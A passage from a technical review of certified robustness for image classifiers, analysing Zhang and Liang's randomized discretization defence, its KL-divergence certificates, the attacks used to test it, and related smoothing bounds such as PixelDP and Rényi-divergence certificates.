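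Dong and Mao keep the exponent 2mδ², which doesn't match the derivation above either. The corrected δ is a difference of two squares, so it factors:

δ = ½ · ( M − √(2U) ) · ( M + √(2U) )

The first bracket is γ, the margin that the attack is sure to leave, so the printed exponent is mγ²/2 times the square of the second bracket. If the second bracket is below 1, the printed result is weaker than the one derived here and therefore valid. If it is above 1, the printed exponent is larger than this derivation from Hoeffding's inequality supports, by a factor of up to four.

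In the example of the seven, M is 0.75 and √(2U) is 0.4, so the second bracket is 1.15. Under the printed formula, 114 votes would be enough to reach a failure rate of one in a thousand, but the derivation requires 149. The printed formula may still be correct, because Pinsker's inequality usually overstates the loss of margin, and the actual remaining margin may be large enough to make up the difference. But Zhang and Liang justify the formula only with the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality, which do not establish it. Certified accuracy is unaffected, since it depends only on whether δ is positive.

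### MNIST and ImageNet

Zhang and Liang used a noise level of 0.15 for MNIST and 32 for ImageNet, whose pixels they kept on a scale from 0 to 255. The table applies the bound to an MNIST digit and to a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. It uses a common budget for the digit and a budget of one grey level for the photograph, the smallest at which Zhang and Liang attacked their ImageNet classifier.

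| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, d | 784 | 268,203 |
| Noise level, σ | 0.15 | 32 |
| Attacker's budget, ε | 0.1 | 1 |
| Greatest l2 length, ε√d | 2.8 | 518 |
| Greatest KL divergence | 174 nats | 131 nats |
| Most that a perfect margin can tolerate | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Largest certifiable ε, σ/√d | 0.0054 | 0.062 |

On MNIST the divergence is about 350 times too large. Even with a perfect margin, the bound could certify a budget of at most about 0.005, or 1.4 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. A margin above 0.73 rules out every attack that changes each pixel by at most one grey level.

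On ImageNet the limit is about 0.06 grey levels. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so an attacker who changes a value must change it by at least one full level. As an l-infinity guarantee, the ImageNet certificate therefore covers no attack that could be saved in such a file. This estimate is consistent with Zhang and Liang's own calculations, in which the ImageNet certificates guarantee nothing unless ε is below 0.1.

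The same certificate guarantees more when the budget is an l2 length. With a perfect margin, it would cover any perturbation shorter than 32, such as a change of 31 levels to a single pixel value or of one level to each of 1,023 values. Those 1,023 values are still under 0.4% of the values in the photograph.

### Why the number of pixels matters

Each pixel that an attacker changes adds to the divergence, but the most that a margin can tolerate is 0.5 nats or less, regardless of the number of pixels. On MNIST, a pixel that moves by 0.1 adds 0.22 nats, so three such pixels exceed the limit, and an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 may move all 784. For a given budget ε, the l2 length of the largest attack grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the certifiable ε shrinks by the same factor if the noise level stays the same.

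For plain Gaussian noise, adding up one bound per pixel gives the exact divergence when every pixel moves by ε. Zhang and Liang nevertheless call the Gaussian bound overly loose and attribute the weak ImageNet certificates to this sum. Pinsker's inequality doesn't explain much of the shortfall either. Using the exact total variation distance instead would raise the MNIST limit only from 0.0054 to 0.0072.

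The bound is loose mainly because it has to hold for every classifier, including one built to detect the perturbation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each noisy MNIST pixel by the sign of the attacker's change to it, then adds up the results. An attack of 0.1 per pixel shifts the total by 78.4, while the noise gives the total a standard deviation of only 4.2. This classifier can distinguish the two noisy images almost without error, and an attacker could exploit it just as easily. If a classifier instead uses only the central pixel, the input divergence is still 174 nats, but the prediction divergence can't exceed 0.22 nats, and no attack of up to 0.1 per pixel can change a label's probability by more than 26 percentage points.

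A real network is somewhere in between, and the KL bound doesn't determine where. A divergence of 174 nats therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues call methods of this kind conservative. They either certify that no adversarial example exists within the budget or give no certificate, and they may fail to certify even when no such example exists.

Higher resolution need not reduce the certifiable ε if the noise can grow with it. Cohen and colleagues point out that objects in larger images stay recognizable under more noise. Doubling the height and width of an image doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so a classifier that made full use of the extra pixels could withstand twice the noise level and keep the same ε. Zhang and Liang's network had not been trained for noise and could not take advantage of this. Relative to the pixel range,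 their noise was slightly weaker on ImageNet (0.125) than on MNIST (0.15), although √d was more than 18 times as large. The problem with high-dimensional inputs persisted in later work on noise-based certificates, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls it the "curse of dimensionality".

### What the guarantee covers

Within its small range, the guarantee holds against any attack, because the proof does not depend on gradients, a loss function or how the attacker searches. No attack, including PGD with EOT, can reduce the margin by more than ‖x − x′‖/σ.

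The defender does not have to keep the network or the noise level secret either. The smoothed classifier is a fixed function of the image, and with enough votes the defence returns that classifier's label almost every time. Only the noise draws must stay unknown until the attacker has chosen an image, because otherwise the votes would not be the independent samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

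Repeated attempts are a smaller worry, because the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, an attacker who submits the same image a million times could expect up to a thousand wrong answers. With ten labels and a remaining margin of 0.1, cutting that rate to one in a billion raises the number of votes needed from 1,821 to 4,585.

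The margin is harder to determine because, as Cohen and colleagues note, nobody can calculate a neural network's label probabilities under noise exactly. The defender has to estimate them from samples, so a rigorous certificate must allow for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 138,000 noisy copies are enough to keep the chance of overestimating the margin by 0.01 or more below one in a thousand.

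Zhang and Liang define certified accuracy as the share of test images that satisfy their condition. Checking the condition requires the clean image and its true label, which a defender does not have in practice. But the margin inequality can also be applied starting from the received image, because the Gaussian divergence is the same from x to x′ as from x′ to x. A defender who receives an image of unknown origin can measure the margin of its majority label and conclude that every image within σ times that margin has the same majority label. That label is correct if the received image is an adversarial version of a correctly labelled image within that distance, but the certificate also holds for a wrong label if the classifier mislabels the original.

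The results above apply to one image at a time. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes work on guarantees for the whole input distribution as scarce, and contributes such a bound for majority votes, also based on margins.

### More noise, less margin

The certified length is σ · M(x). Adding noise increases σ but usually lowers the margin M(x), so it does not always increase the certified length.

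In one example with two labels, the clean image lies at distance 1 from a single flat boundary. In another, it lies between two parallel boundaries, each at distance 1 from the image, with the wrong label beyond both.

| Noise level | Margin, one boundary | Certified length | Margin, two boundaries | Certified length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
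| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.77 | −0.23 | none |

With one boundary, the certified length rises with the noise level but never passes 0.80, although no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the smoothed classifier's label. Raising the noise level from 1 to 4 increases the certified length only from 0.68 to 0.79, but increases the number of votes needed on the clean image from 30 to 355.

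With two boundaries, the certified length peaks at about 0.49 and then falls as the noise increases. Beyond a noise level of about 1.5, most noisy copies land outside the correct region, so the smoothed classifier mislabels the image even without an attack. The two-boundary case is more realistic because real networks have boundaries on many sides of an image. It also matches the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw when they added noise to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

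Classifiers trained with noise tolerate more of it, but their accuracy still falls as the noise increases. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of clean images correctly at a noise level of 0.25 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. To use the KL bound to certify MNIST predictions against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, a defender would need a noise level above 2.8, even with a perfect margin. Szegedy and colleagues had found the digits hardly readable at a noise level of 1.

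## Adding noise and then discretizing each pixel

Adding more noise lowers the divergence but reduces accuracy. A defender can also lower the divergence by discarding information after adding the noise. By the data processing inequality, no operation on the noisy image can raise the divergence, and a coarse one may lower it substantially. Zhang and Liang use a very coarse operation in their defence, randomized discretization (RandDisc), which adds Gaussian noise, replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few colours, and passes the result to a pretrained classifier that needs no further training.

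The defence relies on the colours in an image tending to cluster. A pixel close to one of the chosen colours gets that colour whether or not an attacker has shifted it slightly. For a pixel about halfway between two chosen colours, the added noise determines which one it gets, and a small shift only changes the probability of each.

### The algorithm and the version built to attack it

RandDisc processes an image in four steps:

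1. Draw s pixels at random from the image, with replacement, and add Gaussian noise of level τ to each.
2. Choose k colours from these noisy samples.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to every pixel of the image.
4. Replace each noisy pixel by the nearest of the k colours.

Zhang and Liang drew 100 samples per image and set τ equal to σ. They used two colours for MNIST and five for their main ImageNet tests. The method allows any rule for choosing the colours. They chose one at a time, giving each sample a probability proportional to exp(γd²), where d is the distance to the nearest colour already chosen. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they set γ to 40. After the first colour is chosen, a sample at distance 1 is about ten trillion times as likely to come next as one at distance 0.5, so the colours end up far apart.

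The fourth step defeats ordinary PGD for a bad reason. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its nearest colour, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attack has nothing to follow. To get around this, Zhang and Liang built a smooth version called randomized mixture (RandMix), which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the colours:

x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ · exp(−α‖xᵢ + wᵢ − cⱼ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−α‖xᵢ + wᵢ − cⱼ‖²)

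Here cⱼ is the j-th colour, wᵢ is the noise on pixel i, and α controls the sharpness. As α grows, RandMix approaches RandDisc. They again used a value of 40 for pixels between 0 and 1, at which the two are already close. If the colours are black (0) and white (1), RandMix turns a noisy value of 0.4 into 0.0003 and a value of 0.48 into 0.17.

The attacker runs PGD on RandMix, averaging the gradient over many noise draws as in EOT, and uses the resulting images against both defences. Athalye and colleagues had broken other defences with a related method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient.

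### The cost of the colours and the cost of the pixels

RandDisc uses the image twice, once to choose the colours and once to apply them, and an attacker can influence both. Proposition 1 in Zhang and Liang's paper bounds the divergence between the two discretized images by one term for each:

KL(x̃‖x̃′) ≤ sqε²/2τ² + Σᵢ max over Δ of E[ KL( r(xᵢ) ‖ r(xᵢ + Δ) ) ]

The number of colour channels is q, and r(xᵢ) is the random colour that pixel i receives. E averages over the possible sets of colours, and Δ ranges over every change of at most ε per channel.

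The proof uses the chain rule to split the divergence into that of the chosen colours and that of the finished image given the colours. The defence picks colours from the s noisy samples in the same way for both images, so by the data processing inequality the colours' divergence cannot exceed that of the samples. The attacker cannot influence which positions the defence samples, so each sample adds at most the Gaussian divergence of a single pixel, qε²/2τ², which gives the first term of the bound. Once the colours are fixed, the defence treats each pixel independently, so the pixels' divergences add up, and the proof bounds each one using the worst change the attacker could make to that pixel.

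Two MNIST pixels illustrate the effect of discretization. Suppose discretization turns each pixel exactly black or white, with noisy values above 0.5 becoming white. The noise level is 0.15, and the attacker brightens each pixel by 0.1.

| Clean pixel value | Chance of turning white, clean | Chance of turning white, attacked | Divergence with noise alone | Divergence after discretizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
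| 0 (black) | 0.04% | 0.38% | 0.222 nats | 0.0025 nats |
| 0.5 (midway) | 50% | 75% | 0.222 nats | 0.14 nats |

For the black pixel, discretization cuts the divergence by a factor of about 90, because both versions nearly always come out black. For the grey pixel, it removes only about a third. When there are two fixed colours and the changes are small, a pixel exactly midway between the colours keeps 2/π (64%) of its Gaussian divergence, and any other pixel keeps less.

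If all 784 pixels of a digit were pure black or white, the pixel sum at a budget of 0.1 would be 1.9 nats, compared with 174 for noise alone. Even 1.9 nats is nearly four times the 0.5 nats allowed with a perfect margin.

The colours also add to the KL divergence. At the same budget, each of the 100 samples contributes 0.22 nats, so the first term alone is 22 nats. A fixed palette would add nothing, since the attacker couldn't influence it.

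### Results on MNIST

Zhang and Liang tested RandDisc on the 10,000 MNIST test images, using an ordinary network with 99.2% clean accuracy. The attack ran 40 steps of PGD, averaging 20 gradients per step. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 12.0% with no defence and 94.4% with RandDisc. RandMix did about as well as RandDisc. Plain Gaussian noise was better than no defence but substantially worse than RandDisc, which Zhang and Liang regard as consistent with Gu and Rigazio's disappointing results.

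They also compare the 94.4% with accuracies of 84%, 91% and 93.8% from methods that train a network to be certifiable. They do not say whether these figures are proven lower limits or accuracies under attack, and their own 94.4% is only the accuracy under one attack. Another method they cite had a certified accuracy of 97.7%.

Twenty gradients may be too few here. RandMix with black and white as its colours responds noticeably to a pixel only if the noisy value is between about 0.4 and 0.6. With a noise level of 0.15, a black pixel falls in that range about once in 260 draws, so in most early steps none of the 20 draws has a sizeable gradient for that pixel. PGD uses only the sign of the average gradient, so it still changes the pixel, but based on a poor estimate of the best direction.

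However, there is independent evidence that two-colour discretization works on MNIST. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied discretization without noise. They proved that their network would classify 96.4% of the test digits correctly under any attack with a budget of 0.1. Mądry and colleagues had apparently trained this network adversarially, judging by its clean accuracy, so the figure does not carry over directly to the ordinary network.

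Noise seems to harm that adversarially trained network. The network was 92.7% accurate at a budget of 0.3 without any further defence, and Zhang and Liang found that their random defences made it less robust. They suggest this is because the network was fitted to unmodified images. Yet Chen and colleagues raised its accuracy at the same budget to 97.3% by rounding pixels to black or white without noise. This is probably because a black pixel raised to 0.3 stays below a threshold of 0.5, but noise of 0.15 pushes it over the threshold about 9% of the time.

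### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zhang and Liang used 1,000 photographs from the adversarial attacks and defences competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The organizers had removed images that good classifiers often got wrong, so the undefended network, InceptionResNet-V2, had 99.3% accuracy before the attack. The noise level was 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The attack took 10 PGD steps and, against the random defences, averaged 100 gradients per step.

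The comparison included four other ways of preprocessing an image: reducing each channel to two bits, JPEG compression, a denoiser that penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and resizing the image at random before padding it with zeros. For the first three, the attack again used smooth approximations. Accuracy under attack was:

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
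| Two bits per channel | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Denoising | 25.5% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| RandMix | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| RandDisc | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Zhang and Liang write that RandDisc and RandMix consistently beat the other defences, but at a budget of one grey level, plain noise did slightly better than RandDisc. The difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. In this test, discretization clearly helps only at the larger budgets, where RandDisc is 16 to 18 percentage points more accurate than noise alone.

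Unlike on MNIST, discretization without noise helps little here. When Zhang and Liang varied the noise level from 0 to 64 at a budget of 1, both RandMix and plain noise had very low accuracy at level 0. With the best noise level for each, RandMix was 7.4 points more accurate than plain noise. Using more colours improved accuracy on clean images but reduced robustness.

Choosing the colours separately for each photograph also improved accuracy. With a fixed palette of eight colours, RandMix's accuracy fell from 60.3%, 48.8% and 30.5% at the three budgets to 51.7%, 33.6% and 15.9%. The first three figures differ from those in the table by up to two points, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. A fixed palette removes the first term of Proposition 1, but more pixels presumably fall between its colours.

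Averaging more gradients made the attack much stronger, with diminishing returns, and Zhang and Liang chose 100 partly to limit computation. Replacing the loss with one from Carlini and Wagner made little difference, giving 61.0%, 49.0% and 26.4% for RandMix. This is some reassurance that the original loss did not weaken the attack, though the search was otherwise the same.

On ImageNet, adversarial training had the opposite effect from the one it had on MNIST. An InceptionResNet-V2 network trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method was only 18.4%, 10.7% and 5.8% accurate under PGD at the three budgets. Adding RandMix raised this to 62.9%, 54.2% and 39.5%, better than any result with the ordinary network. Zhang and Liang suspect that the ImageNet network was weaker and left more room for improvement. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that the MNIST network already thresholds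 its input, so it has little to gain from a second threshold.

### The competition attacks and the cost on clean images

Zhang and Liang also downloaded the three best attacks from the competition and used them to make adversarial examples with a budget of 8. They put their defences in front of the same adversarially trained network and used milder settings, with a noise level of 16 and ten colours. They left out random resizing because it was the same method as the competition's second-placed defence.

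| Defence | Mean accuracy over three attacks | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 55.1% | 33.8% |
| Second place | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Third place | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| Two bits per channel | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| JPEG compression | 45.8% | 21.3% |
| Denoising | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.2% | 66.3% |
| RandDisc | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| RandMix | 71.1% | 67.2% |

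These attacks were not designed against RandDisc. Its accuracy was 72% at a budget of 8, but a white-box attack at half that budget reduced accuracy to 29% to 40%, depending on the network, so the 72% mostly shows that these attacks are weak in this setting. Plain noise provides most of the benefit, and even rounding to two bits beats the winning entries on average. The winner did best against the first attack, at 87.3%, probably because the same team submitted both the attack and the defence, and trained the defence on that attack.

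On clean images, RandDisc was 88.6% accurate and RandMix 92.7%, compared with 97.1% for the network alone. These figures appear to belong to the milder settings, because Zhang and Liang report them alongside the competition results and the 97.1% differs from the ordinary network's 99.3%. If so, the loss of clean accuracy would be larger at a noise level of 32 with five colours. Zhang and Liang describe making RandDisc robust without losing clean accuracy as an open challenge.

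### How much the certificate proves

On ImageNet, the bound for RandDisc was about a third of the bound for plain noise, at about 44 nats for a budget of one grey level. The colours account for only 0.15 nats, since the noise is strong relative to the budget, and the rest comes from summing over 89,401 pixels. For small budgets, the divergence grows with the square of the budget ε, so cutting it to a third raises the certifiable budget by a factor of √3, from 0.062 to about 0.11 grey levels with a perfect margin. Accordingly, Zhang and Liang found that both defences had useful certificates only at budgets below 0.1.

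For the MNIST certificates, Zhang and Liang reduced the number of terms in the sum by shrinking each digit before applying RandDisc. They kept the largest value in each small window, then enlarged the result for the classifier. Taking a maximum never increases the largest change to a pixel, so the attacker's budget stays the same. For budgets between 0.07 and 0.1, they used windows two pixels wide at every fourth position, which leaves 7 by 7 pixels. If these 49 pixels were all black or white, together they would contribute only 0.12 nats at a budget of 0.1, and a margin above 0.49 would be enough for a certificate.

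With this change, Zhang and Liang report certified accuracy above the undefended network's accuracy under attack at every budget, which means above 12% at a budget of 0.1. But the KL divergence from choosing the colours does not depend on the size of the image. With 100 samples and a noise level of 0.15, it reaches 0.5 nats at a budget of 0.015, and no image can be certified beyond that budget, however large its margin. A fixed black-and-white palette would solve this, and the theory allows one, but Zhang and Liang describe sampling the colours from each image. Their larger MNIST certificates therefore do not follow from the settings they give.

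Shrinking the digits also lowered accuracy under the actual attack, so the version with the best guarantee was not the one that performed best.

The first of the calculation's two shortcuts is in finding the worst change Δ to each pixel. Zhang and Liang check only the corners of the allowed cube, where every channel changes by the full ε, giving eight cases for a colour pixel. This works for small changes because the leading term of the divergence is quadratic in Δ and never negative, and such a function peaks at a corner. Zhang and Liang argue instead that the divergence is roughly linear for small changes, but the linear term is zero because the divergence has its minimum at Δ = 0. On ImageNet, where useful budgets are below 0.1 and the noise level is 32, the error from checking only corners should be negligible. On MNIST, with one channel and two colours, a larger change in the same direction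 always increases the divergence, so checking both ends is exact.

Sampling is a more serious weakness. The probability that a noisy colour pixel is nearest to each of five colours has no simple formula, so Zhang and Liang propose adding noise to the clean and attacked versions many times and comparing how often each colour results. At a budget of 0.1, the average divergence per pixel is only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Two sets of n draws from the same five-colour distribution would show an average divergence of about 4/n by chance, so it takes about 800,000 draws per pixel just to make this error as small as the divergence being measured.

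On average, this error overstates the divergence, which is the safe direction, but the estimate for a particular image can still be too low. The margin is also estimated from samples. Zhang and Liang do not give the number of draws or a confidence interval for either estimate, so their certified accuracies are estimates of what the theorem would guarantee.

### When the colours are far enough apart

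Chen and colleagues asked when pixel discretization can work. Their discretizer adds no noise and uses one palette for a whole dataset, so they could study the role of the colours separately. The colours in a good palette must be far enough apart that an attacker cannot move a pixel from one to another, and they must represent the images well enough for a classifier to remain accurate.

Both conditions hold in an idealized model where each pixel is one of a few true colours plus a deviation of at most Γ/8, and the true colours are at least Γ apart. If the algorithm finds every true colour to within ν, and Γ exceeds 16ν, an attacker with a budget of 5ν cannot change which colour any pixel gets. The deviation, the attack and the palette error add up to less than Γ/2, so the original colour is still the nearest. The classifier then only has to tolerate small errors in the palette.

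MNIST comes close to this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. To certify a digit, Chen and colleagues listed the colours that an attacker could force on each pixel and checked that the network labelled every combination correctly. They gave up on digits with too many combinations, and at a budget of 0.1 the limit was 2³⁰. They certified 96.4% of digits at that budget, 69.0% at 0.15 and 4.3% at 0.3. The other 95.7% at 0.3 had too many combinations to check, so the low share does not show that attacks exist.

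They then built palettes from the most common pixel values in each dataset and attacked the defended networks with BPDA. For networks with ordinary training, and no retraining on discretized images, the results were:

| Dataset | Colours | Budget | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 0.1 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 38.1% |
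| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 2 | 95.0% → 91.3% | 4.2% → 7.6% |
| German traffic signs | 300 | 8 | 97.4% → 96.8% | 7.8% → 16.2% |
| ImageNet | 300 | 1 | 94.5% → 89.3% | 27.5% → 34.8% |

The two ImageNet accuracies under attack are probably too high, because the attack had only one step. On CIFAR-10, using fewer colours made the network misclassify most clean images before it made the network robust. With two colours, clean accuracy fell to 24.2%, and accuracy under attack was only 15.9%. Retraining on two-colour images raised these to 68.5% and 46.7%. This was a real gain in robustness, but clean accuracy was still far below its level without the colour reduction.

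CIFAR-10 contains about four million distinct pixel colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters among them. On a typical MNIST digit, an attacker could change the assigned colour of 47 of the 784 pixels. On a typical CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could choose among about 300²⁷⁶ discretized versions. Chen and colleagues conclude that discretization is unlikely to make a fragile classifier robust except on the simplest datasets.

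Their conclusion does not settle the case of RandDisc, which adds noise and picks its colours from one image at a time. The colours of a single photograph may well form tighter clusters than those of a whole dataset, and Zhang and Liang's comparison with a fixed palette supports this. But the divergence bound on ImageNet is evidence against tight clusters, because a photograph whose pixels all lay close to the chosen colours, relative to the distance between colours and to the noise, would keep far less than a third of its Gaussian divergence.

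### From pixels to patches

Two later works tried to improve on the bound or on the choice of colours. Vijitbenjaronk's University of Illinois thesis, *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization* (2019), maps inputs at random to a relatively small set of points. It combines information theory with computational geometry to bound the accuracy of any classifier. According to its abstract, the guarantee is easy to estimate for each input when the classifier is in use, and depends less on the number of input values than earlier guarantees did.

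Dong and Mao discretize small square patches instead of single pixels. Neighbouring pixels are related, so patches should form clearer clusters than isolated colours. Their first method, patched RandDisc (pRD), cuts the image into separate patches, adds noise and replaces each patch with the nearest of k typical ones. The second, sliding-window RandDisc (swRD), uses overlapping patches and gives each pixel a weighted average of the values from all the patches that contain it, with more weight on better matches.

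They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network and a 20-step PGD attack. For comparison, they trained another network with TRADES:

| Defence | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.6% | 71.3% | 63.5% | 47.4% | 22.0% |
| RandDisc, 10 colours | 82.6% | 59.1% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| pRD, 2×2 patches, k = 10 | 62.8% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
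| swRD, 4×4 patches, k = 25 | 77.6% | 74.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% | 62.0% |

The RandDisc row is the only independent measurement of the defence on CIFAR-10 here, and it probably understates what RandDisc can do. Dong and Mao give a noise level of 4 for their own two methods and treat RandDisc as the special case of patches one pixel wide, so they presumably gave it the same noise, whereas Zhang and Liang had used 32 on ImageNet. However, the attack may have been too weak, in which case the true accuracy would be lower than measured.

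The patch results depend even more on the quality of the attack. Dong and Mao do not mention averaging gradients over the noise, or any smooth substitute for the step that picks the nearest patch. It is unclear how PGD got a useful gradient through the defence, or whether it attacked the plain network instead. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 more than halved the accuracy of TRADES but lowered that of swRD by only six points. Such a small drop could mean that the defence is very robust or that the attack could not follow the gradient. Chen and colleagues had also argued that their objections to discretizing pixels extend to patches.

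Dong and Mao also claim higher certified accuracy than RandDisc, but their measurement is not a certificate because it covers only one perturbation per image, not every perturbation within the budget. For each clean image and the one adversarial version that PGD had found, they drew the typical patches 10,000 times, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each set of results and estimated the divergence between the two mixtures. They acknowledge that this estimate changes greatly with the number of Gaussians in the mixture. They estimated a lower divergence for RandDisc under small perturbations and for the patch methods under large ones.

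They leave out the sum over pixels or patches because they found it was only about 10⁻⁵ nats. That is hard to believe for CIFAR-10 at the larger budgets, because with a noise level of 4, moving one pixel by 8 from the midpoint between two colours adds about 1.2 nats.

Proposition 1 does not give a useful bound for pRD. RandDisc uses only 100 pixels to choose its colours, which limits the divergence from that step. pRD's choice of patches depends on every patch in the image, so the same proof bounds the divergence from that choice only by the Gaussian divergence of the whole image, which is 6,144 nats at a noise level of 4 and a budget of 8.

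### No independent attack on RandDisc

No outside team appears to have published an adaptive attack on RandDisc, although Zhang and Liang released their code and data. RandDisc is also ineligible on two grounds for *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public ranking of robust classifiers. *RobustBench* excludes classifiers with zero gradients, such as those that discretize their input, and random classifiers, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably.

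Randomized Squeezing, which adds uniform noise and then rounds each channel to fewer bits, is the most similar defence to have been tested against such an attack. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* and defeated it themselves by combining BPDA with EOT. On ImageNet, their attack took about 45 steps to give a chosen wrong label a probability of 0.6 when the noise was up to 0.1 of the pixel range, and about 140 steps when it was up to 0.2. Zhang and Liang's attack on ImageNet had the easier goal of causing any wrong label, but it stopped after 10 steps.

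## Other measures of divergence and the guarantees they give

For plain Gaussian noise, Zhang and Liang's argument certifies perturbations of length up to σ times the margin, so never more than σ. Some of this weakness comes from the KL divergence and some from Pinsker's inequality, which turns the divergence into a loss of margin. Other researchers replaced one or both of these steps, and Cohen and colleagues found the greatest length that can be certified from the label probabilities alone. Comparing the other results with that length shows how much each step weakens the guarantee.

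The comparison depends only on p₁, the probability of the correct label on noisy copies of the clean image, and p₂, the probability of the most likely wrong label. If there are only two labels, with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the margin p₁ − p₂ is 0.98, so KL divergence with Pinsker's inequality certifies the label against perturbations of length up to 0.98σ.

### A guarantee from differential privacy

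Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first guarantee for noisy classification in 2018, with a method called PixelDP. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, credits them with noticing a connection to differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. A randomized procedure meets the standard if changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome from P to at most eᵃP + b, where a and b are small. PixelDP treats the image as the database and the attacker's perturbation as the change.

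The attack then leaves the correct label with a probability of at least e⁻ᵃ(p₁ − b), and raises the wrong label's to at most eᵃp₂ + b. The correct label stays ahead if

p₁ > e²ᵃ · p₂ + (1 + eᵃ) · b

A standard formula from the privacy literature says which perturbations the noise covers. For a of at most 1, it is every perturbation shorter than

σa / √( 2 ln(1.25/b) )

The defender can choose the a and b that give the largest certified radius. In the example, the best choice is a = 1 and b ≈ 0.25, which certifies a radius of only 0.55σ.

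Most of the loss comes from the formula. For a perturbation of 0.55σ and a = 1, the smallest b that works for Gaussian noise is about 0.013, roughly a twentieth of the value the formula requires.

### The Rényi divergence and the nearest change of label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, built on PixelDP but used the Rényi divergence. For distributions Q and P with densities q and p, the divergence of order α is

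D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[ (q/p)^α ]

E_P is the average over draws from P. A higher order α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under Q than under P. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with noise level σ and means a distance r apart, it is αr²/(2σ²), which is α times the KL divergence. The data processing inequality also holds for the Rényi divergence, so the divergence between the label distributions is at most αr²/(2σ²).

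Li and colleagues then avoid Pinsker's inequality by finding the label distribution nearest to the clean one in which the correct label is no longer ahead. In that distribution, the top two labels tie and the others keep their relative proportions. Its divergence from the clean distribution is

−log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · ( ½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) )^(1/(1−α)) )

An attack cannot change the most likely label if its input divergence is smaller than this expression. Setting the input divergence, αr²/2σ², equal to the expression and solving for r gives a certified length for each α, and the defender uses the longest.

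In the limit where α approaches 1, the result is a KL certificate without Pinsker:

r = σ · √( −2 log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) ) )

In the two-label example, the nearest tie gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its KL divergence from the clean distribution is 1.61 nats, whereas Zhang and Liang's condition allows only 0.48. Using 1.61 as the limit raises the certified length from 0.98σ to 1.80σ, with the same noise and still using KL divergence. Rényi divergence of the best order, about 1.4, raises it further to 1.91σ.

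The direction of the KL divergence matters in this step. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the same in both directions, but the divergence from the clean labels to the tie is only 0.64 nats, which would certify a budget of 1.13σ. RandDisc's bound uses this less favourable direction, so removing Pinsker's inequality from it would raise the tolerable divergence in the example only from 0.48 to 0.64 nats, and the certifiable budget by about 15%.

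Li and colleagues also apply the argument to Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With a noise scale of λ, the argument certifies any perturbation whose absolute pixel changes add up to less than −λ log(1 − p₁ + p₂). In the example, this bound is 3.91λ, compared with 2.30λ for PixelDP. No better bound of this kind is possible when there are two labels.

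### Training for a longer certificate

The certified length grows as the classifier becomes more reliable under noise. Li and colleagues therefore combined noise at test time with stability training, which Zheng and colleagues had designed to keep predictions steady on noisy images. They call this stability training with noise (STN). They do not claim that the training alone is a defence, and their network was vulnerable without noise at test time.

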